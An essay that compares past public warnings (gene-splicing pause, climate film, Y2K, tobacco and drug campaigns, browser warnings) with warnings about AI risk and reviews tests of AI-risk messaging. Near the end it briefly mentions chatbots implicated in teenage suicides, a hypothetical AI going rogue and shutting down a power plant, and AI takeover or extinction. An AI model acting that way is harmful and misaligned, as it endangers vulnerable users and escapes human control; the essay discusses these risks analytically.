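In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack feared the virus's genes would end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

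Biologists had reason to take SV40 seriously. About ten years earlier, researchers had found it in some batches of polio vaccine, and many people who received the vaccine had developed antibodies to it. But nobody had shown that gene splicing could make anyone ill.

Berg gave up his experiment, but other laboratories began asking for materials to do similar ones. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee,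 and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

When biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments, Time's *Doomsday* could find no precedent since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Some biologists were unhappy about the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Francis Black of Yale had already argued, at a 1973 meeting on laboratory safety, that precautions would slow cancer research and that scientists who believed in that research's goal should accept some risk. But the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the pause.

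In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, joined by some lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed that most gene-splicing research could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, along with rules on using bacteria and viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. Congress debated bills on the subject but never passed one.

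The scientists acted partly to keep control of the decision. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that researchers feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. In a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" model for scientists governing themselves and questions whether others should copy it. In an open letter at the time, the Boston branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the Asilomar participants that the public should share in such decisions.

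### The public dispute in Cambridge

The public joined the debate anyway in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. On June 8, 1976, the weekly Boston Phoenix ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, announced a public hearing and warned that scientists might create something that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. One residents' committee wrote that an accident with DNA could be worse than a nuclear explosion, because the deaths would be slower.

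Crowds filled City Hall for the hearings. In July the council voted five to four to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, and it later extended the halt by another three. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that less restricted gene splicing could continue and called for a national moratorium.

The council also appointed nine residents to a review board. They included a doctor, a nurse and a former city councilor, but no scientists engaged in research. The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he joined the other eight councilors in approving the board's recommendations.

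In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that historians have paid too much attention to the national debate and too little to what happened locally. Biotechnology companies came to prefer towns with clear rules, because investors feared unpredictable public opposition more than regulation. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had followed Cambridge in adopting their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

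The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines. The warning may have been mistaken, or the precautions may have prevented accidents in the first years, when nobody knew how large the danger was. The pause was also short and limited, so it did little harm compared with most policies. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, emphasizes a different harm, the five years of recrimination between scientists and the public. In 1977 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to the history of science magazine Distillations.

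The narrow warning about gene splicing also left out ethical questions and deliberate misuse. In the early 1970s, Americans had been debating whether anyone should alter human genes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how attention moved after Asilomar to accidental releases of microbes and who should regulate them. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was both overblown and underblown, because people thought about accidents and ignored bioterrorism.

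### *An Inconvenient Truth*

Scientists had been warning about climate change for decades when *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in American cinemas in 2006. In the film, former vice president Al Gore explains the evidence and calls on the audience to act. The only specific suggestions appear during the credits, and most are small, such as changing a light bulb, driving less and checking tire pressure.

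Jessica Nolan's *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) tested the film's effects on moviegoers and, in a second study, on students. Watching it increased their knowledge of the causes of warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to reduce emissions. But when she contacted the students a month later, their willingness had not necessarily led to action.

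Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, used sales records rather than people's own reports to test whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets. A carbon offset is a payment toward a project that reduces emissions, such as planting trees, to make up for the buyer's own. The records covered 12,902 offsets sold by Carbonfund, a non-profit, over about two years. Jacobsen compared areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas farther away. If the film persuaded people to buy offsets, sales should have risen more in the nearby areas, but only while it was in cinemas.

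In June and July 2006, offset sales in the nearby areas rose by about 50% relative to the others. By October the difference had disappeared. Most of the offsets covered one year, so people who still cared could have bought another the following summer, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Carbonfund didn't send a specific reminder when an offset expired, so he couldn't tell whether people had lost interest or forgotten.

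The 50% increase was small in absolute terms because these purchases were rare. Jacobsen estimates that the film led to 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth $16,150. Even if every other seller had the same increase, the total would have offset the yearly emissions of only about 5,500 American households. He notes that the film could matter much for the climate only if it changed opinion and behavior more widely. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, but there was no comparison group, so other news may explain some or all of the rise.

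Gore's party affiliation may have affected how people received the warning. In *An inconvenient source?*, Yeo, Binder and colleagues edited a clip from the film to present the speaker as a politician, a scientist or anonymous. Viewers were more likely to say they would do some things with the information, such as discuss it, when the speaker was identified as a politician or a scientist. The politician seemed to have this effect partly by making viewers feel worse. Jacobsen found no clear evidence that the film led to fewer offset purchases in conservative areas, although conservatives who buy offsets may not be typical.

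Nobody has measured the film's effect on policy. Jacobsen wanted to test its effect on political support for climate laws but lacked precise enough data. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, but it died in the Senate. The film may have helped the bill pass the House, but the public concern of 2006 was not enough to make it law.

### The bug with a deadline

Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. Many systems could therefore read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted scattered errors in payrolls and accounts, while others predicted that power, transport and banking would fail together and bring about "the end of the world as we know it".

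The Y2K warning came with a deadline of January 1, 2000, and a known repair, which was to check code and fix or replace it. Governments in English-speaking countries responded enthusiastically. President Clinton created a council in February 1998 to coordinate the American effort, and Britain and Australia started similar programs. Some people stored bottled water and canned food. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion (*If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, The Conversation) to $500 billion (*The Y2K scare*, Quiggin 2005).

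Almost nothing went wrong when the year 2000 began. Quiggin writes that the most serious failure reported within an hour of midnight in Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date.

Quiggin, an economist, thinks most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. His main evidence comes from countries and organizations that prepared less. Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The Australian and American governments planned to withdraw nonessential embassy staff from some countries they considered unprepared. But Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin also argues that there was evidence of this before 2000. Many organizations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, and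 the consulting firm Gartner had predicted that about a third of all failures would occur that year, yet no critical systems failed.

Defenders of the spending reply that the comparison is misleading. According to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, the £1.6 million that critics said Italy had spent covered only the running costs of its coordinating committee. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that less prepared countries depended less on technology and were used to coping when it failed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that if the usual account of the bug was right, places with older computers should have had more trouble.

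Both sides cite a survey, taken before the date change, in which more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches. The public noticed almost none of these glitches. The American council took this as evidence that the problem was widespread. Quiggin infers that companies could cheaply fix most errors as they appeared, and that only critical systems needed a major effort in advance.

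The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the work was necessary. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some problems but considers these relatively minor. The market research company IDC estimated that overstating the danger had cost the world $70 billion, as Barton reported in The New Zealand Herald. That is less than a quarter of even the lower estimate of total spending, so it doesn't support the view that most of the money was wasted. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected the figure, saying that IDC had compared his country with places that relied far less on computers. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, credited media hype with speeding up the repairs in the final months and said serious disruption could have occurred without it.

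Quiggin had predicted in 1999 that the Y2K bug might never cause problems, so he has a reputation to defend, but so do the consultants and officials who did the repairs. Neither the American nor the Australian government seriously studied whether the money was well spent. He explains this by who would get the blame. A manager who recommended waiting could lose her job or be sued if anything broke, while one who spent too much could always say the repairs had worked. Extreme predictions also made an expensive program look like a sensible middle position.

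### How AI compares

The table compares the four cases with AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Gene splicing | Climate | Y2K | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm beforehand | Two destroyed cities | None from the technique | Gradual and hard to trace to a cause | Minor glitches | Real, but far smaller than the predicted catastrophe |
| Clear request | Yes in 1945–46, no in the film | Postpone two types of experiment | General, with small household changes | Repair systems | Ranges from checking answers to a worldwide halt |
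| Agreement among experts | On the danger, but not on policy | Enough for a pause, then public disputes | Strong on the cause | On the bug, but not on its severity | On many failures, but not on extinction |
| Deadline | None | A meeting within months | None | January 1, 2000 | None |
| Who profits | Weapons makers, from the arms race | Companies, later, from clear rules | Fuel companies, from delay | Consultants, from repairs | AI companies, from continuing and perhaps from hype |

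Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond poorly to warnings about human extinction from AI, so *The Day After* is an awkward example for them. They reply that nuclear war was a concrete danger to people in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions still remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Many of the people behind the nuclear treaties of the 1950s and 1960s had such memories themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this to the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to one's own life, but nobody has memories like these of an AI takeover.

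This reply is plausible for the atomic scientists, whose warnings reached a huge audience only after Hiroshima, although secrecy had kept them from speaking earlier. It is less plausible for the film. Its American viewers had mostly seen destroyed cities only in pictures, and they did not start a new movement despite those pictures. In response to the other warnings, biologists stopped their experiments and governments repaired their computers without any earlier disaster. But those warnings needed action from a limited number of laboratories and organizations, so they don't show that an unfamiliar danger can mobilize millions of people.

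AI has already caused some visible harm, including the suicides in which chatbots played a part and the attack on Hugging Face. These harms make warnings about chatbots and poorly controlled agents easier to believe. They lend less support to warnings about extinction, because listeners still have to accept that much more capable systems would behave in similar ways.

The biologists and the Y2K campaigners told people exactly what to do, and most of those who needed to act did. The two films offered general hopes or small household tips, and their measured effects faded or never led to action. This fits research on fear appeals, in which messages worked better when they described an effective action.

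The 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause for six months was also specific, but no leading laboratory paused in response. Berg's letter had the advantage that its signatories were doing the research themselves and belonged to a small community whose members depended on one another's good opinion. Most people who signed the 2023 letter had no power to stop a training run. Amodei, who proposed in 2026 to coordinate the pace of AI progress, is closer to Berg's signatories because he runs a company that would have to comply, but Berg was not asking competitors to give up billions of dollars in revenue.

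Experts can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about how large it is, as they did over Y2K. People who warn about AI therefore need to specify which claim the experts support. A panel of residents, like the one in Cambridge, is one way to handle the remaining disagreement. Its nine members, who had no research to protect, listened to both sides for weeks and reached a unanimous decision that even the mayor voted for. Their question was much narrower than whether AI could end humanity, but a similar panel could consider whether a company should test hacking agents while they are connected to the internet.

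Y2K had a fixed date, January 1, 2000, which made delay difficult and let everyone see whether the predictions came true. Nobody can honestly name such a date for an AI catastrophe, and a campaigner who invents one risks a public false alarm. But Berg and his colleagues set a deadline without predicting when a disaster would happen. They asked for a meeting early the next year, so other scientists knew roughly when the gene-splicing restrictions would be discussed again. AI campaigners could likewise ask a legislature to vote, or a company to publish a safety report, by a particular date.

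Y2K consultants had a reason to exaggerate because they earned money when people heeded the warning. AI companies mostly earn money when people keep using and funding their products despite warnings, although hype can help them too. The blame that Quiggin describes may also work differently for AI. A Y2K manager who did too little could expect to be blamed, whereas an AI company that moves slowly risks losing customers to a rival immediately, and much of the harm from moving too fast may fall on other people. Lawsuits and inspections could change this by holding companies responsible for more of that harm. But fear of lawsuits also encouraged organizations preparing for Y2K to spend heavily on precautions without checking whether they were needed.

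## Earlier warnings to users: cigarettes, drugs and computer security

People who warned about nuclear war, gene splicing and Y2K mostly wanted governments, laboratories or companies to act. Product warnings address users, who can often act alone and immediately. Researchers have also tested some product warnings more rigorously, by randomly assigning people different labels and recording what they did next. Without such a trial, a warning's effect is hard to determine, because governments that put new labels on cigarettes often raise taxes or restrict advertising at about the same time.

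### Pictures on cigarette packs

In 1966 the United States became the first country to require warnings on cigarette packs. Half a century later, the American warnings were still short texts on the side of the pack, with wording from 1985. More than 120 countries require pictures of the harm smoking causes, according to *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021). Congress ordered pictures for American packs in 2009, but tobacco companies sued. In 2012 an appeals court ruled against the pictures the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed, saying that the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that they reduce smoking.

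The court was too harsh, but the research did have a gap. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (2016), Noar, Hall and colleagues combined the existing experiments and found that pictures worked better than text on 20 of 25 outcomes, such as intentions to quit. But most of those experiments showed the warnings on a computer screen, and only one, with 56 smokers, measured whether they smoked less.

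Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, ran a much larger trial with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. Participants brought in their cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff stuck labels on the packs. One randomly chosen group got the existing text warnings on the side, while the other got a picture with text on the top half of the front and back. In the picture group, 40% stopped smoking for at least a day because they were trying to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

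For every 100 smokers, the new labels led about six more to try to quit and two more to stop for a week. The effect is small for individuals but potentially large across a country, and pictures cost little to keep on packs once the lawsuits are over. Brewer and colleagues compare the labels with a national advertising campaign, Tips From Former Smokers, which raised quit attempts by 3.7 percentage points and cost $54 million for three months of advertisements.

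The pictures did not raise smokers' ratings of their own likelihood of harm, which averaged 3.4 out of 5 in both groups. But smokers with pictures on their packs felt more fear and disgust, thought about the harm more often and talked about quitting more often. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, a follow-up analysis found that the pictures worked because they were upsetting and memorable. A poll on beliefs about smoking would have shown no effect, even though more people were trying to quit.

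The trial relied on participants to report their own quit attempts, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. About a quarter had tried to quit in the month before the trial, so the participants may have been more willing to quit than most smokers. The new labels were also larger and more prominent than the old ones, so it is impossible to say how much the pictures alone contributed.

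Strong and colleagues ran a smaller but longer trial and found no effect on smoking. For three months, 357 daily smokers in San Diego bought cigarettes from the study's website in their usual packs, in blank packs or in packs with graphic Australian warnings. Those with graphic packs thought more about quitting but smoked about as much as the others, and saliva tests for a by-product of nicotine confirmed this. Only 16 of the 357 had stopped for a month by the end, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the larger trial. The researchers had also recruited only smokers who were not ready to quit, and labels may work mainly on people who already half want to do what the label recommends.

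### The "truth" campaign

The American "truth" campaign tried to keep teenagers from starting to smoke. It was launched nationally in 2000 by the American Legacy Foundation, which tobacco companies had to fund under a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states. Its advertisements attacked the industry, often by quoting the companies' own past statements, and avoided telling teenagers not to smoke. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programs, describes an advertisement in which young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking.

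*Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) used annual surveys of about 50,000 students. The share who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. Students in television markets that had received far more of the advertisements were less likely to smoke. The researchers used this pattern to estimate that smoking would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounted for about 22% of the decline, which CrimeSolutions translates into roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

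Most of the decline had other causes. The settlement that paid for "truth" also restricted cigarette advertising, and tobacco companies raised their prices after signing it. The researchers adjusted for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but the markets with more "truth" advertisements may have differed in ways the study did not measure. One of the researchers, Cheryl Healton, also had an interest in the result because she was president of the foundation that ran the campaign.

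For a second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (2009), Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues interviewed the same 8,904 adolescents every year. The risk of starting to smoke was 20% lower for every additional 10,000 gross rating points of advertising, or about 100 viewings per person in the target audience. They estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying cigarettes by the end of 2004.

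*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) also describes an attempt at a randomized test in seven communities, two of which received extra "truth" advertising. Awareness of the campaign rose only modestly in those two, and the experiment found no significant differences in outcomes. Because exposure differed too little between the communities, this is weak evidence that the advertisements don't work. The experiment does show that paying for more advertisements doesn't guarantee that more people notice them.

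Davis and colleagues then compared individual students by how often they remembered seeing the advertisements. Those who remembered seeing "truth" more often were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered seeing "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign paid for by the tobacco industry, more often were more likely to say that they would smoke soon, although they were no more likely to start. This fits the idea that teenagers respond better to an exposé than to advice from a role model. However, teenagers who dislike smoking may pay more attention to advertisements against it, and fewer than half of the students completed all three surveys.

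It is also doubtful that the effect lasted. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found no link between the amount of "truth" and state advertising in a person's area at 18 and whether they started smoking over the next year or two. Florida had run an earlier campaign that served as the model for the national one. After Florida's campaign ended, teenage smoking there kept falling at first, but by 2006 it had risen again among those aged 16 or older, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010). The study had no comparison state, so something else may have caused the rise. Laroia and Slaiman, who want a similar campaign about AI, claim that "truth" and new laws "permanently shifted American behavior", but both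 results cast doubt on this.

### The anti-drug campaign that may have backfired

While "truth" was on the air, the US government ran a larger campaign against illegal drugs. Congress appropriated more than $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO. Advertising agencies made most of the advertisements for free. Some taught young people how to refuse drugs, some presented alternatives such as sport, and others described the harm drugs do.

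*The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarizes the official evaluation of the campaign. Interviewers questioned an initial national sample of 8,117 young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004. More than 94% remembered seeing or hearing at least one anti-drug message a month, and the typical young person remembered two or three a week. GAO notes that they also liked the advertisements. But those who had seen more of them were no less likely to use marijuana.

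The evaluation even found signs of a reverse effect. Among young people who didn't use marijuana, 82.3% of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month said at the next interview that they definitely wouldn't use it, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. Young people who had seen more advertisements were also slightly more likely to start using marijuana between the last two rounds of interviews.

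Exposure to the advertisements wasn't random, so the young people who saw more of them may have differed in other ways. The evaluators adjusted for many of these differences and checked whether exposure came before the change in attitude, which makes a reverse effect plausible but doesn't prove it. The finding of no benefit is more secure, and GAO reviewed the methods and judged it credible. The drug policy office that ran the campaign disagreed. Scheier (2011) also disputes the finding and reports positive effects from his own analysis.

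Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the advertisements may have made drug use seem common. An advertisement that teaches teenagers how to refuse marijuana implies that someone is likely to offer it to them. The evaluation supports this explanation, because young people with more exposure to the advertisements believed more strongly that others their age used marijuana. The lack of benefit is easier to explain, because young people had already heard many anti-drug messages at school and at home, and the campaign added only about a minute a week.

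The government later rebranded the campaign as "Above the Influence" and linked avoiding drugs to independence and personal goals. Michael Slater and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, report that young people who had seen more of the new advertisements were less likely to start using marijuana. They caution that their evidence, like the earlier evaluation's, was self-reported.

Without a proper evaluation, officials could have called the original campaign a success, because marijuana use among young people fell between 2002 and 2004 and the audience remembered and liked the advertisements. The evaluation cost $42.7 million, less than 4% of what Congress had appropriated for the campaign by then.

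### The antidepressant warning

In October 2004 the FDA told manufacturers to put its strongest type of warning, printed in a black box, on the labeling of all antidepressants. The agency had combined the results of 24 short trials involving about 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The warning advised doctors to weigh this risk against the need for treatment and to monitor young patients closely. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

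The warning had a large effect on prescriptions. Christine Lu and colleagues studied records from 11 American health plans in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (2014). By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below its earlier trend among adolescents, 24% below among young adults and 14.5% below among older adults, whom the warning did not cover. News coverage probably contributed, since many people would have heard that antidepressants were dangerous but not which age groups the warning applied to.

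Some of these patients may not have needed the drugs, so less treatment wasn't necessarily worse treatment. Researchers disagree about whether people died or were injured as a result. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported that American youth suicides had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004 and argued that falling prescriptions might have been the cause. Critics replied that most of the fall in American prescriptions came after that rise in suicides.

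Lu and colleagues found no change in suicide deaths. But poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a proxy for suicide attempts because records of attempts were incomplete, were 22% higher than expected among adolescents and 34% higher among young adults. This was about two extra poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected in a letter to the BMJ that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other national data showed no similar increase.

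The debate continues. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on Lu's study, published a review with colleagues in *Health Affairs*. They selected the studies with the strongest designs and concluded that the warnings had reduced depression care and had been followed by more poisonings and suicides among young people. They found no evidence that the warnings had improved monitoring or prevented suicides. Many other things affect suicide rates, so even a well-designed comparison over time can't settle whether the warnings raised or lowered them.

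The fall in treatment is well established, and it shows that a strong warning can change behavior without improving judgment. The FDA wanted doctors to prescribe carefully and watch their patients, but many patients went without the drug, including adults for whom the agency had found no increased risk.

### Warnings in web browsers

Computer security researchers can observe behavior directly, because browsers can record whether people heed a warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. The warnings were about malware (harmful software), phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and SSL errors, which mean that the browser can't confirm it has a secure connection to the right site. The table shows how often people clicked through each type of warning to the site.

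| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Many security experts had assumed that users ignore almost all security warnings, but people heeded more than three quarters of the malware and phishing warnings. These warnings fill the window and interrupt people just before the danger, which they can avoid by leaving.

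SSL warnings did worse, probably in part because most are false alarms, such as when a site's owner has let a security certificate expire. Someone who clicks through to a familiar site in that situation usually comes to no harm, so a high click-through rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

The difference between the browsers is harder to explain. Their users may differ, and Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, so people who returned to the same site didn't see the warning again. In a later experiment, Felt and colleagues showed some Chrome users a warning that looked like Firefox's. They estimated that the warning's design explained between a third and a half of the gap.

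### How people stop noticing

People pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly, even when it is accurate and important. Psychologists call this habituation. It differs from the distrust caused by false alarms, because a person who no longer notices a warning hasn't decided whether to believe it.

Bonnie Anderson and colleagues observed habituation with brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). During the scans, participants looked at security warnings and other computer images, many of them more than once. Activity in the parts of the brain that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. It dropped less when the warning's appearance changed, for example with a different color or slight movement.

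Anthony Vance and colleagues combined brain scans with a field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), because scans alone can't show whether people become less careful. They first scanned people on five consecutive weekdays while tracking their eye movements. Attention to repeated warnings recovered only partly overnight. In the field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings less as time passed, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

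Cigarette warnings also become less effective over time. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, cites a study of smokers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in which both text and picture warnings lost some of their impact, though Canada's pictures lost less than Britain's text. The effect in the four-week American trial might also have shrunk if the trial had run longer, since a pack-a-day smoker sees the label about 600 times a month.

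People's attention to a repeated warning fades more slowly if its appearance changes, but it still fades. Showing fewer warnings may help more, because attention partly recovers between exposures. Users can easily stop noticing a permanent line under a chatbot's text box saying that AI can make mistakes, because it looks the same on every visit and never interrupts them.

### Labels, prices and defaults

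The warnings with the clearest effects reached people just before they acted, when they could immediately do something safer, such as putting the cigarette back or closing the web page. The anti-drug advertisements reached most young people when nobody was offering them drugs, and most of those who didn't use marijuana already intended to avoid it. The "truth" campaign is an exception, because it seems to have worked through television, when viewers weren't necessarily about to smoke. It may have succeeded by telling teenagers something new and giving them a reason to be angry with tobacco companies.

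Taxes can work on people who ignore labels. In *Curbing the Epidemic* (1999), the World Bank estimated that a 10% increase in the price of cigarettes reduces smoking by about 4% in rich countries. If a government raises taxes in the same year it introduces graphic labels, anyone who simply compares smoking before and after will attribute some of the tax's effect to the labels. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of Canadian data that linked graphic labels to less smoking and another of 60 countries that found no such link. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but they have been too short to show how many people would quit for good because of a national label.

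Browsers can also change people's options instead of only informing them. For some websites, they block insecure connections and offer no button for continuing. Like a ban, this works even on people who haven't read the warning, but it also stops those who have a good reason to proceed.

A warning can make the safe choice the default without removing the alternative. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Felt and colleagues, describes a redesign of Chrome's warning with simpler text, a prominent button for returning to safety and a less visible route to the site. Nearly 30% more users stayed safe, but most people still did not understand the threat. The researchers credited the improvement to a design that steered people toward the safe choice, and concluded that they had failed to explain the danger.

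## Which messages about AI risk have been tested

Researchers who tested cigarette labels and browser warnings could observe what people did after seeing them. Most tests of warnings about AI measure only what people say, such as which of several messages they prefer, how likely they think a catastrophe is, or whether they would sign a petition. People can prefer one message to all the others without it changing anyone's mind.

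### Jobs and children against extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested for the Seismic Foundation which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They compared six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wrote three messages of similar length on each theme and showed them to 1,063 Americans from five online panels.

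Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result when it says they did worst "across all demographics", because they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while women were especially drawn to messages about children.

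The researchers used a method called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. The person picked the most compelling of the four and the least compelling. Across the whole sample this makes 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown.

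Suppose people rated two invented messages, one about jobs and one about extinction. If they picked the jobs message as best 1,416 times and as worst 531 times, its score would be (1,416 − 531)/3,540, or +0.25. If they picked the extinction message as best 531 times and as worst 1,239 times, its score would be −0.20. The jobs message scores much higher, but the scores don't measure how many people either message would persuade. To measure that, researchers would have to give each person one message or none, then offer everyone a petition to sign. The table shows three possible results.

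| Invented result | Sign after no message | Sign after the jobs message | Sign after the extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages work | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Neither works | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both put people off | 10% | 8% | 5% |

The same scores could occur with any of the three results, because people can say which message they find more compelling even if neither would persuade them. Respondents also pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the 18 scores average about zero however good the messages are. A negative score for the extinction message therefore doesn't mean that it backfired.

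People can answer very differently when they don't have to choose between dangers. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. It found that 70% of voters would hold a company liable if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% would do so if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. A blackout is much less serious than extinction, but the nearly equal figures show that many people can support acting on a danger even if it loses a forced choice.

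Forcing people to choose between messages is useful for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, since people might otherwise rate every message highly. But three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" pulled down the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. Better-written messages might have improved the score for extinction too.

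### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for existential risk partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They may then minimize or reject the message. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then puts them off.

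The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI, and some of their results fit it badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. In focus groups on the risks to children, participants were not too uncomfortable to discuss death, and kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

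Several studies, including Hoes and Gilardi's randomized experiments with news headlines, found that reading messages about extinction raised people's estimates of the risk, which suggests that people don't reject these messages. Reviews of fear appeals also give little reason to expect that most people will turn away from such warnings.

A weaker version of the argument, that people might accept that AI could kill them and then avoid thinking about it, is harder to dismiss. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

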